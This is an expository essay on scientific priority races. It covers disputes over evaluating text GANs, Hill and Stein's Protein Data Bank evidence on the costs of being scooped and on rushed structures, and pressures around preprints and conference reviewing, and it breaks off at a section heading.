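The MILA paper's state-of-the-art claim rested on BLEU alone. Human raters scored both GANs of the MILA type very low, yet the recurrent one's BLEU score was less than a point below the ordinary language model's, although its output included "a little girl is wearing dogss". BLEU also ranked the two GANs in the opposite order from the raters. Semeniuta and colleagues also tested BLEU on real text that they had damaged. Scores hardly changed when they deleted words at random and did not drop when they removed whole topics.

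The best-rated GAN used reinforcement learning and was first trained as an ordinary language model. Its lead of 0.12 over the ordinary model was smaller than the variation between its own training runs, and by other measures its sentences were less varied. When Semeniuta and colleagues searched for the best settings, they found that very small amounts of adversarial training worked best. They concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the ordinary model.

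In October 2018, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, found a way to score GANs on the standard test for language models, which measures how much probability a model gives to the real next character. They estimated this probability by running the generator 2,000 times at each position and counting how often it produced each character. Scores are in bits per character, and lower is better. Random guessing among 27 characters scores 4.75, and good language models of the time scored between 1.19 and 1.40. A recurrent GAN that, like MILA's, had no ordinary training first scored 3.31. SeqGAN scored 1.85 after ordinary training but worsened to 1.99 after adversarial training. Tevet and colleagues also mentioned MILA's grammar test and objected, as Goldberg had, that simple grammars do not capture the complexity of natural language.

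Caccia and colleagues followed in November with an explanation of why text GANs had looked so good. Researchers can adjust a language model's "temperature", which controls how closely it sticks to the most likely words. A low temperature gives cleaner sentences but less variety, and at zero the model writes the same sentence every time. Caccia and colleagues found that the variety of the generator's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, an effect similar to lowering the temperature. On a test that ignores variety, this looks like an improvement.

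They showed how much this mattered on SeqGAN's benchmark, where lower scores are better. Four published GANs had scored between 6.91 and 8.74, and an ordinary language model scored 9.40. Lowering that model's temperature to 0.4, with no further training, brought its score to 5.50, better than all four. As with Google's beam size in 2014, changing one easily adjusted setting made more difference than choosing between published methods.

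For a fair comparison on news text, Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN from the best features of earlier ones. They tried 300 combinations of settings for it and only a sixth as many for the ordinary model. Across a range of temperatures, the ordinary model wrote better text than every GAN at every level of variety. They did not test the MILA system, and most of the GANs they tested relied on reinforcement learning, so the result is stronger evidence about text GANs in general than about the disputed paper.

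In 2019, two years after the MILA preprint, DeepMind had more success with MILA's original goal of training a text GAN without ordinary training first. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues wrote that they believed they were the first to do this successfully. Their system came close to an ordinary language model on several measures, but its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was much worse, at 154 against 42. They also showed that a good BLEU score proves little, because a simple program that chose each word by looking at the previous four scored 20.67, almost the same as real text at 20.73, yet wrote very poor sentences. NeurIPS's 2019 summary of the reviews called the paper important but found no convincing argument in it for switching to GANs.

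### How long the correction took

The first careful measurements appeared about twelve months after the MILA preprint, and Caccia and colleagues' explanation appeared about seventeen months after it. Semeniuta did his work as an intern at Google, Tevet's team was mostly at Tel Aviv University, and most of Caccia's co-authors were at MILA itself. None of them set out to answer the MILA paper specifically, and there was no regular place to publish such an answer. A later proposal for a conference track of published critiques was meant to provide one.

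All three corrections first appeared as preprints. The paper by Caccia and colleagues did not appear at a peer-reviewed conference until ICLR 2020, almost three years after the dispute, so researchers who relied only on reviewed papers would have waited much longer for that correction. This is the best evidence for LeCun's side.

Goldberg's prediction about citations was only partly right. Tevet and colleagues cited the MILA preprint, but only to criticise its test. Semeniuta and colleagues credited the technique to Gulrajani's paper and did not cite MILA's. Caccia and colleagues, who worked at MILA themselves, did not cite it either.

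## What the losers of a race lose: evidence from protein structures

Nearly all the captioning labs of 2014 got their papers published, but there is no record of anyone who saw the rival papers and gave up. Such records do exist in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals in the field require researchers to upload their results to a public archive before publication, so the archive includes finished projects whose papers never appeared. The economists Hill and Stein used it to compare the winners and losers of 1,611 priority races. The losers did worse but still got a substantial share of the credit.

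### How the archive records a race

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape is much harder. To find it, a team usually grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them, and builds a model that fits the pattern of scattered rays. This can take months or years.

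Each protein has one correct structure, and 91% of teams look for it with the same X-ray method. Two teams working on the same protein should therefore end up with nearly the same model, and the second paper mostly confirms the first. In economics, by contrast, two papers on how a minimum wage affects employment may use different data and methods, so the first to appear does not necessarily scoop the other.

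The Protein Data Bank is an archive of more than 150,000 structures. A team uploads its structure around the time it submits its paper to a journal, and the archive records the deposit date. The data stays hidden, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper has come out after a year, the archive releases the structure anyway. The archive also groups proteins by how closely their amino acid chains match.

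Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if separate teams deposited the same or a similar protein (a match of at least 50%) and the second team made its deposit before the archive released the first team's structure. The team with the earlier release date won. Because both teams deposited before either structure was released, the losers had finished theirs without seeing the winner's. Dasgupta and David had pointed out that a second team usually can't prove it would have succeeded alone, but the deposit dates prove it for these teams.

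In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on an enzyme and its partner protein in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine caught up and deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. The two teams had found essentially the same arrangement, but after five years Irvine's paper, in *Science*, had 52 citations and Leiden's, in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, had 39.

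Between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the sample (about 5%) were in a race like this. Hill and Stein left out races that ended less than two weeks apart. Since the losers of very close races lose the least, leaving these races out probably makes the average penalty look slightly larger.

### Whether the better team wins

If stronger labs usually won, their papers would get more citations anyway, and the comparison would exaggerate the value of coming first. About 28% of winners came from a top-50 university, against 22% of losers, and winners were more often in North America and less often in Asia. But the measured quality of winners' and losers' structures was almost identical.

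Hill and Stein also used the authors' past record and university to predict how many citations each team would normally get, with a formula fitted to projects that were not in races. Winners' predicted citations were only 0.68 higher than losers', against a sample average of about 12. So the order of finish was close to random, which makes sense when a failed experiment or a slow reviewer can delay a team by several weeks. Adjusting for the differences between teams reduced the estimated citation penalty from about 24% to 21%.

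The release date does not always show who published first. Hill and Stein's online appendix (2024) compares release dates with the journals' own dates for the 99 races where both were available, and the order agreed in 83% of them. Mistaking some winners for losers, and vice versa, would make the penalty look smaller than it is.

### The cost to the paper

The table gives the average for winners and the corresponding figure for losers after the estimated penalty.

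| Outcome | Winners | Losers | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | 85% | 3% lower |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | 26% | Nearly 20% lower |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 23 | 21% lower |
| Among the 10% most cited papers of the year | 15% | 11% | 24% lower |

Most losing teams still published, because they had done the work and could try many lower-ranked journals. Losers were 2.6 percentage points, or about 20%, more likely than winners to leave a project unpublished, but few teams in either group did.

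In structural biology, the loser of a race gets 79 citations for every 100 the winner gets, or 44% of the total. Leiden's 39 citations were 43% of the two papers' total. Economic models of races often give the winner everything, as in the one where Alice, Bob and Carol compete for a prize of 20. The gap in citations is smaller than that, but still enough to make coming first worth an effort, and Hill and Stein found in a companion study that competition led teams to hurry and do worse work.

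Hill and Stein still found a citation penalty when they kept only races over proteins with identical chains, rather than similar ones. The penalty was 25%, though the smaller sample makes that estimate less precise.

### Why journals account for most of the gap

The citation penalty could come from readers, who might prefer to cite whoever was first, or from editors, who might reject the second paper from the most widely read journals. To separate the two, Hill and Stein looked at races in which both papers appeared in ranked journals. The loser's penalty in these races was 16%, but it fell to 4% when they compared papers in the same journal, so nearly three-quarters of the gap came from where the papers appeared.

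Leading journals openly want new results. *Science*, for example, asks reviewers whether a paper's conclusions are too similar to published work. Of the scooped papers that appeared in journals like *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review on the day the team lost the race, and about 60% had already been accepted. At the lower-ranked *PLoS One*, 60% were under review and just over 20% had been accepted. This evidence is indirect, because journals do not publish lists of rejected papers, but it suggests that a team scooped before submitting to a top journal has almost no chance there. One publisher would only share its submission dates anonymously, because it did not want public evidence that it printed scooped papers. A few journals, including *PLoS Biology*, promise to consider them.

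Losers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's got as many citations as the winner, while those about eight months behind got only half as many. Some of that difference may reflect the teams themselves, since discouraged teams may also be slower.

Hill and Stein conclude that teams who want citations should try the best journal first, even if they fear being scooped. Top journals took about 120 days from submission to acceptance, compared with about 90 for lower-ranked ones, but the journal accounts for most of the citation gap between winners and losers of a race.

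### The cost to careers

Hill and Stein also followed the scientists for five years after each race, not counting the race papers themselves. Scientists on losing teams were 6% less likely to publish another paper linked to the archive and 2% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences. Those who carried on published about as many papers as the winners, but the losers' later work received 20% fewer citations.

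The effects were worse for novices, meaning people who had published their first paper within the previous seven years. About 47% of novices on winning teams published in the life sciences in the next five years, against 41% of those on losing teams. Losing novices also received 34% fewer citations to their later work, while more experienced scientists who lost received 16% fewer.

These figures need more caution than the ones for single papers. It is surprising that losing one race should reduce citations to a scientist's other papers by as large a share as it reduces citations to the race paper. A paper in *Science* may bring jobs and grants that lead to more attention later. The winners may also have been slightly stronger in ways that their records did not show, and such differences could add up over five years. After ten years, the citation gap across all scientists had shrunk to about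 3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although fewer races were old enough to include.

### Reputation against priority

Hill and Stein next divided the teams into high and low reputation, based on the citations each team would normally expect. When both teams were in the same group, the winner received about 55% of the pair's citations. A high-reputation team that beat a low-reputation one received 65%, but a low-reputation team that beat a high-reputation one received only 46%, less than the team it had beaten.

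They explain this with a simple model. Readers don't have time to judge every paper thoroughly, so they combine their impression of the paper with what they know about the lab:

perceived quality = λ × impression of the paper + (1 − λ) × average quality of the lab's work

λ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when a quick reading reveals more about the paper. The first paper also gets a fixed bonus for priority, and the reader cites it if its perceived quality plus the bonus is at least as high as the rival's perceived quality. If the two labs are equally respected, the reputation terms cancel out and only the bonus matters, so the winner's share should be the same for two famous labs as for two obscure ones. Otherwise, reputation adds to the bonus if the more respected lab publishes first and works against it if that lab publishes second.

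In the unequal races, the measured quality of the structures was about the same on both sides, so the famous labs do not seem to have earned their extra citations with better data. The model is one possible explanation. Another is that readers are more likely to come across a famous lab's paper, as Rubin and Schneider argued and as probably happened with Google's captioning paper.

### Teams that learn of their defeat earlier

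In the main sample, the losers had already finished and could change little. Hill and Stein found another 1,778 projects in which a team had collected its X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams could still hurry, expand the project or drop it.

The online appendix gives an example. A project's value grows with the time *m* that the team spends on it, as ln(1 + *m*), and each unit of time costs 0.5. The team should stop at *m* = 1, after which more time would add less value than it costs. Now suppose a rival publishes just as the team is starting, and the credit still available shrinks by about 10% for each unit of time that passes. If the work costs as much as before, the team should stop sooner, at *m* = 0.70. But if the rival's published structure makes the work easier and halves the cost, the team should continue until *m* = 1.58, longer than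 it had originally planned.

The real teams mostly took longer, spending 1.4 years more on their projects than teams that had deposited before losing. Their papers were more likely to include several structures, and the titles used the word "structure" less and words like "function" and "mechanism" more. They also more often used a technique that starts from a known similar structure, which the winner had just provided. The second paper in these cases often did something the first had not.

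The expanded papers still had a citation penalty of 28%, compared with 21% in the main sample. This probably understates what teams lose from an early defeat, because the archive has no record of teams that gave up before depositing anything.

### What biologists expect to lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 scientists who had published papers linked to the archive and received 822 replies. They asked each scientist to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance of being scooped before publication. They then asked what would happen if a rival published the same result in *Science*. The second column of figures below covers every project or race in the data. The third covers cases closer to the imagined project, in which one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was scooped soon after depositing.

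| | Scientists' estimate | All data | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The fairest comparison for the risk is between the scientists' estimate of 27% and the measured rate of 8%, which is still more than a threefold overestimate. Some of the gap may come from how scooping was defined, since Hill and Stein counted only rival structures of the same or a similar protein, while a biologist might feel scooped by any paper with the same main idea. Only 9% of the people they emailed replied, and those who worry most about scooping may have been more likely to answer. But neither problem easily explains why respondents expected to lose 59% of their citations. Hill said of scientists in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want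 to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

The less prominent scientists were slightly more pessimistic, expecting to lose 61% of their citations while the others expected to lose 58%. The reputation results give some support to their greater pessimism.

This fear affects how people work. About 80% of the respondents said they rarely or never circulated a preprint before journal publication. Yet *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints in the life sciences* reports that only about 2% of respondents to a survey by bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, said they had lost priority or their preferred journal by posting a preprint. People who answered that survey may be unusually fond of preprints, but 2% is very low for something so many biologists worry about.

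### Whether machine learning is kinder or harsher

The penalty for losing a race could be smaller in machine learning than in structural biology. Two teams with the same idea rarely produce the same paper, because they choose different datasets, settings and comparisons, so the second paper usually adds something. Hill and Stein make a similar point about economics. A dated preprint also gives the losing team some protection.

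The computer vision researchers Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) argue in *ArXiving Before Submission Helps Everyone* that this protection is very valuable. Their example is an activation function, a small formula that a neural network applies to the output of each of its units. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel posted it on arXiv in June 2016 as SiLU, and ICLR rejected their paper. In 2017, a Google Brain team proposed the same function under the name Swish, which became popular while SiLU went unnoticed. The main deep learning libraries later adopted the original name because of the dated preprint. The case matches the 46% result for proteins, since being first brought little attention until others checked the date.

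Other differences suggest a larger penalty in machine learning. A biologist whose paper *Science* rejects can send it to another journal the same week, whereas a machine learning team must wait for the next conference. Mishkin and colleagues simulated an author who keeps resubmitting to a conference that accepts any given paper with a probability of 0.2. About half of all papers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) are still unaccepted after three attempts, and rivals can publish the same idea in the meantime. Real reviewing depends partly on quality, so a strong paper should be accepted sooner, but the delay is still much longer than the few months between deposit and release in the protein archive.

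Early visibility may also matter more in machine learning than in biology. Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, found that papers accepted at leading computer science conferences received 65% more citations in the following year if they were posted on arXiv before acceptance rather than afterwards, after allowing for the authors' standing, the conference and the time on arXiv. They stress that this does not prove that early posting causes the citations, since authors may post their best work first. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) found that in some new fields, though not in others, the first papers collect far more citations than later ones, largely regardless of quality. Machine learning constantly opens new topics, so teams that arrive second in them may have more to lose than biologists do.

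Machine learning's closest equivalent to the protein archive is the public record of submissions to ICLR, which includes rejected papers. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025 and looked for simultaneous discoveries, defined as pairs of papers from the same year, by different authors, that had a similar influence on later work. Of 483,809 possible pairs, 162 passed the filters, and only four of those were on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that preprints are the reason. A team that sees a rival's preprint cites it, and the two discoveries then look like one paper following another.

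If that is right, preprints might hurt the second team as well as protect it, by making its independent work look like a follow-up. But the search kept only papers with at least three citations from other ICLR papers, so it would have missed scooped papers that nobody cited. The result also seems at odds with the experience of a PhD student interviewed by Zhou and colleagues, who thought that people in his field had similar ideas all the time because everything now comes down to deep learning.

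Huang also found that 71.2% of the submissions that ICLR did not accept never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. Among scooped protein projects, 85% were published. The figures are not directly comparable, because ICLR turns papers down for many reasons and most of those authors had not lost a race, whereas every protein team had a finished structure. Still, they suggest that a paper turned away in machine learning is much less likely to appear elsewhere than one turned away in structural biology.

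How far apart the teams finish probably matters most. The captioning labs finished within weeks of each other and lost about as little as the biologists who were less than a month behind. A machine learning team that is six months behind has to convince reviewers who can already read the rival's paper.

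## How racing lowers quality: evidence from protein structures

Structural biologists who lose a race get about a fifth fewer citations than the winner, and on average they expect the loss to be much larger, so they have a reason to hurry. Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank in *Race to the Bottom* and found that hurrying makes the work worse, especially for the most important proteins, because they attract the most rivals. Few other fields could have provided this evidence, because it requires a score for how well a team did the work that does not depend on how interesting the result is. The Protein Data Bank has such scores for nearly all its X-ray structures.

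### Why the most important work gets rushed

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists work on the same idea, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each first invests in starting the project, which in structural biology means trying to grow a usable crystal of the protein. The more a scientist invests, the more likely she is to succeed. If she does, she decides how long to work on the structure before publishing it. Extra time improves the structure by less and less, but also gives her rival longer to publish first.

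A scientist who knew she had no rival would stop improving her work once its quality was rising no faster than the discount rate, which is how quickly a reward loses value with delay. The risk of a rival gives her another reason not to wait, so she stops sooner. She hurries most when the winner gets much more credit than the loser, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when she is nearly sure that a rival exists.

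The model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects the most. They invest more in getting an important project started, so more of them succeed in starting it, and each faces a greater risk of being scooped. Importance doesn't directly change the best time to stop work, because it raises the value of careful and careless work in the same proportion.

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a structure's quality after a time *m* is 1 − e^(−m), so that it rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The discount rate is 0.25. A rival is certainly at work and finishes at an average rate of one per unit of time, so the chance that the rival is still working at time *m* is e^(−m). The first team to publish gets full credit for its work, and the second keeps a share *s*. The scientist's expected payoff is then:

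e^(−0.25m) × (1 − e^(−m)) × (s + (1 − s)e^(−m))

From left to right, the factors are the loss from delay, the quality of the structure and her expected share of the credit. The table gives the value of *m* that maximizes the payoff.

| Situation | Share the second team keeps | Best time to stop | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | – | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Citation penalty measured in protein races | 79% | 1.44 | 0.76 |
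| Second team keeps half | 50% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Citation penalty that biologists expect | 41% | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Winner takes all | 0% | 0.59 | 0.44 |

With no rival, the scientist stops when quality's growth rate falls to 0.25, the discount rate. If the winner takes all, she also risks losing everything, at a rate of 1, so she stops earlier, when growth falls to 1.25. The 79% and 41% rows use the measured and expected penalties from Hill and Stein's earlier study. Compared with having no rival, the measured penalty lowers quality by only 0.04 in this example. Overestimating the penalty lowers it by another 0.14.

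Unlike in this example, a scientist in the full model may or may not have a rival, and a rival may hurry in response, but the no-rival figure is a useful standard in both. Hill and Stein show in their appendix that a planner who wanted the result and did not care who got the credit would stop at the same point as a scientist with no rival. Tiokhin and colleagues have modelled a similar trade-off in which competition leads researchers to collect smaller samples.

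### Measuring importance and quality separately

Hill and Stein used citations only to estimate importance. Citations cannot measure quality here, because a poor structure of a famous protein may get more of them than an excellent structure of an obscure one. Hill and Stein started with what a scientist would know before beginning a project: the type of protein, its organism, the gene that codes for it and the number of papers already published about it. They then used a statistical procedure to select the characteristics that best predicted how highly a structure's paper would rank for citations in its first three years.

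They call this predicted rank the structure's potential. Human proteins and proteins that many people have already written about tend to have high potential. The prediction accounts for only about 18% of the variation in citation ranks, so it is a rough guide to any single protein, but the predicted and actual ranks matched well on average.

For quality, they combined three scores that the archive itself calculates or checks:

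- **Resolution** is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so lower is better. Below 1.5, researchers can make out individual atoms. Above 4, the positions of single atoms are meaningless.
- **R-free** compares the finished model with about 10% of the data, which the researchers set aside while building it. A perfect model scores 0, and a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63.
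- **Ramachandran outliers** are places where the protein's backbone bends at an angle that real proteins rarely adopt. They usually indicate mistakes.

Scientists can improve these scores by spending more time on a structure. Adjusting the temperature or acidity further may produce a better crystal and therefore sharper data, and refining the model for longer can make it fit the data more closely. In 2014 the archive ran its checks on all the structures it already held, so the scores of old and new structures are comparable.

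The archive also shows roughly how long each team took, from collecting its X-ray data to depositing the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, often the slowest step, so Hill and Stein trust their timing results less than their quality results. They studied 20,434 structures, keeping only the first one released for each protein because later teams would not have been racing to be first.

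### Important proteins got worse structures

Hill and Stein compared high-potential protein structures, at the 90th percentile of potential, with low-potential ones at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential structures were in a priority race, and the rate for high-potential ones was more than 60% higher. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Their resolution was roughly 0.3 ångströms worse, and the average structure has a resolution of 2.2 ångströms.

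When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse in quality, so the gap probably isn't just a result of careless labs choosing glamorous proteins. The difference in time shrank to about six weeks, which could be due to chance. The quality gap also remained among structures published in the same journal, so differences in journal standards don't fully explain it either.

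The most direct comparison gives less support to the theory. Teams that were in a race finished about five months sooner than other teams, but the quality of their structures was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear. Some hurry because of a rival who never appears, while others are in a race without knowing it, so actual races are a poor measure of who felt threatened.

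To get around this, Hill and Stein used the fact that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely than others to be in a race, probably because of their medical uses. This extra competition was associated with projects about two months shorter and structures 0.2 standard deviations worse. The method assumes that human proteins get worse structures only because more teams compete over them. Hill and Stein found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex than other proteins, but all their measures of complexity concern size, and a small protein's structure can also be hard to solve.

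### Were the important proteins harder to solve?

If important proteins are harder to solve, they would get worse structures even without a race. To check for this, Hill and Stein first controlled for each protein's weight and its numbers of atoms and amino acids. Size was strongly related to quality, but controlling for it reduced the gap between high- and low-potential structures by only about 10%.

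A protein's size doesn't capture everything that makes its structure hard to solve. For example, changing a single amino acid can determine whether a protein forms a neat crystal or none at all. So Hill and Stein turned to structural-genomics groups, whose scientists worked on similar proteins but had less reason to race.

Structural genomics groups are large, publicly funded projects set up after the success of the Human Genome Project. They try to solve the structures of as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they produced about a fifth of the structures in the sample. One of them, the Structural Genomics Consortium, describes itself as "less influenced by personal, institutional or commercial gain". Of the groups' structures, 19% led to a published paper, compared with 83% of those from other teams, mostly in universities and companies.

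For the least important proteins, university and company teams produced structures of about the same quality as structural-genomics groups did. Quality fell for both as importance increased, but much more steeply among the university and company teams. Those teams also spent less time on important proteins, while the structural-genomics groups spent slightly more. Hill and Stein attribute these differences to competition. By this measure, competition made structures of important proteins 0.4 standard deviations worse and over four months quicker to produce, relative to those of less important proteins.

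The estimate of 0.4 accounts for somewhat more than half of the original gap of 0.7. The rest could arise because important proteins are a little harder, or because structural-genomics groups also care somewhat about priority. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because of the second possibility. The estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty rises with importance by the same amount for both kinds of team. That seems plausible, but the structural-genomics groups chose their proteins differently, and theirs were on average smaller, simpler and less studied.

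The comparison also shows that fast work need not be bad. On average, the structural-genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other teams, partly because they often did not stop to write a paper.

### What scientists say they would do

In May 2023, Hill and Stein emailed a survey to almost 100,000 researchers in structural biology and nine other experimental fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology but not computer science. About 9% replied, and 8,237 people answered all the main questions. Respondents read a randomly assigned version of a scenario in which they had promising early results. Differences between the versions can therefore show how a rival affects a scientist's plans, without the results being distorted by some proteins being harder to study than others.

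Structural biologists expected more competition for more important projects. Among 309 who had published work linked to the archive, those who imagined a project bound for a journal like *Science* or *Nature* put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% among those who imagined a project for a mid-ranked specialist journal.

The survey then described a rival as either very likely (above a 90% chance) or very unlikely (below 10%). Biologists planned to submit their paper after 11 months when a rival was likely and after 17 when one was unlikely. The survey also listed six things they might do before submitting, such as repeating key experiments, running extra ones, checking code and proofreading. An index of these checks was only 3.4% lower when a rival was likely. Plans for extra experiments and proofreading fell most clearly. Fewer biologists planned to repeat the main experiment,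 but that difference could be due to chance, and plans to check code hardly changed.

Respondents planned to finish six months sooner while skipping very few checks, which is surprising. They may have intended to work longer hours or put other projects aside. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners, a problem Hill and Stein acknowledge. The survey is better evidence that rivals make scientists hurry than of how much quality they give up.

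In every field, respondents who expected a rival planned to finish sooner, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. But the expected chance of a rival rose with a project's importance much more in structural biology than elsewhere. Structural biologists largely agree on which proteins are worth solving, whereas researchers in fields with less clearly defined problems may not all see the same opportunities. Important work in those fields is probably rushed too, but the difference between important and unimportant work should be smaller.

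Hill and Stein expect the same pattern wherever researchers can recognise an important problem in advance, lose something by coming second, and improve their work by spending more time on it. Much of machine learning fits this description. Many labs saw the opportunity in image captioning at the same time in 2014, and several later improved their scores through routine tuning. But the field has no agreed score for how carefully a team did its work, so the protein figures can't show how large the effect is in machine learning.

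### Repairing rushed work

The harm a hasty paper does depends partly on how easily others can improve it. In 1960, the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of over 5,000 proteins from more than 700 species, based on egg samples he had collected. If he had feared a rival and published a year earlier with 350 species, another ornithologist could have added the rest without repeating his work.

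In Hill and Stein's example, a team could spend a year on a protein structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms, or rush it in six months and get a less detailed one at 3.0. If the team rushes, anyone who wants 2.5 has to grow a new crystal and collect new data, which takes another year. Reaching 2.5 ångströms then takes 18 months of work in total instead of 12.

Most of the weaknesses in the 2014 captioning papers were easy to repair. Google's team, for example, could try a different beam size without training a new network. A flawed set of test photographs would be harder to fix, like a bad crystal, because every team that had used it would have to rerun its tests.

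Later work repaired most of the damage to protein structures. Hill and Stein compared the best deposited version of each protein with the quality they would expect from a structural-genomics group, and found that later versions had closed about 75% of the gap. But the first improvement took 3.1 years to appear on average, and the best version took 4.1 years.

The delay matters most to people who need precise structures. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but Hill and Stein cite a rule of thumb that designing a drug requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35% of the structures from university and company teams missed the resolution cutoff, and about 45% missed the R-free cutoff. Fewer drugs targeted proteins whose best available structure missed these cutoffs. Poor structures may not have caused this, since a company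 that wants to develop a drug has good reason to pay for a better structure.

Hill and Stein estimated the cost of the repairs by counting repeat structures of proteins that somebody had already solved and multiplying the count by the price of solving one. The strictest count, 18,963, includes only structures that fully improved on the first version. The broadest, 54,816, includes every repeat. At $80,000 to $160,000 per structure, the total since the archive opened in 1971 is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

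The upper figure is too high to be a fair estimate of the cost of racing, because it counts every repeat as a repair of rushed work. Labs also solve known proteins again for other reasons, such as to see how a drug attaches to them. Even the strictest count includes structures that may have improved because of better equipment. Hill and Stein also concede that the second team may save time by starting from the first team's structure. But their total leaves out the cost of waiting three or four years for a good structure. A figure near the bottom of the range is easier to defend, though it still assumes that racing made the repeat work necessary.

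Structural biologists once avoided this waste through an informal custom. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. Hill and Stein's model supports the custom. Having several teams try to grow a crystal is useful because any of them might fail, but once one team has a good crystal, a second adds little except pressure to hurry. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

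Hill and Stein suggest making the rewards for coming first and second more equal, as journals that accept scooped papers are trying to do. In *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, they also propose public funding for collaborative projects whose members share the credit. They do not claim to know how much competition would be best for science, since competition may also make researchers work harder.

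### Pressure to publish many papers

Scientists often blame careless work on "publish or perish", the pressure to produce a long list of papers. Racing is a different problem, in which a researcher may hurry because a rival could publish the same result first. A researcher whose hiring committee will count her papers has a reason to hurry even if nobody else is studying her topic.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, used a simulation to show that pressure for quantity can lower standards without any race. In it, 100 labs test hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. A lab can always publish a new positive result but never a new negative one. Careful labs make fewer mistakes but take longer over each test. Now and then an old lab closes, and a new one replaces it, copying the methods of a lab with a successful publication record.

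Their formulas show why careless labs do so well. A careful lab, making the effort that labs start with in the simulation, detects 80% of true effects, and so does a careless lab making the least possible effort. But the careless lab wrongly reports an effect in 67% of its tests of false hypotheses, compared with 5% for the careful lab. It also runs more tests, so it publishes almost nine times as many papers. About 88% of its findings are false, compared with 36% of the careful lab's.

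In the simulations, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose. Careless methods spread because the labs that used them had more successors, even though no lab cheated or decided to lower its standards. Letting labs repeat one another's experiments slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in research published between 1960 and 2011, mainly in the social and behavioural sciences. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. For small effects, average power was only 24%, and it had not improved over the period, although statisticians had been complaining about low power since 1962. The simulation offers one possible explanation, but the reviews alone cannot show that it is correct.

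People who worry about publish or perish often point out that young scientists have much longer publication lists than their predecessors. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, checked whether they really produce more by comparing the first ten years of publications by researchers who started publishing in the late 1990s and in the early 2010s. The study covers more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions, in five areas of science, engineering and health that do not include computer science.

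The later group had 22% to 46% more papers, depending on the field, but those papers had 39% to 62% more authors. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the largest shares to those listed first and last, output per researcher changed by between −9% and +8%. The 8% increase, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared when Leibel analyzed the data in other reasonable ways.

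Longer publication lists are therefore weak evidence that young scientists are cutting corners to produce more. But Leibel did not measure the quality of the papers, and Smaldino and McElreath's mechanism could favour careless labs even if average output stayed the same. The result also has little bearing on racing, because a researcher who writes no more papers than her predecessors can still rush each one to beat a rival.

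The protein evidence suggests that racing caused the quality gap. Pressure to produce many papers should affect all of a lab's projects, but the same senior scientists did worse work on proteins likely to attract rivals. In the survey experiment, only the chance of a rival varied in the question about time and checks.

The two problems also need different remedies. If hiring committees read a candidate's three best papers instead of counting all thirty, researchers would have less reason to publish so many, but they would still want to be first with those three. Journals that accept scooped papers make losing a race less damaging, but they don't help a researcher who needs a longer publication list.

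## How conference reviewers treat the second paper

In structural biology, most teams that lose a race still publish. In machine learning and computer vision, conference reviewers must decide whether the second paper contains anything new, and by then they may be able to read the rival's preprint. The large conferences have rules to protect teams that worked independently, but the rules vary a good deal and protect a team much better on its first submission than on a resubmission.

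### How a rival preprint counts against a paper

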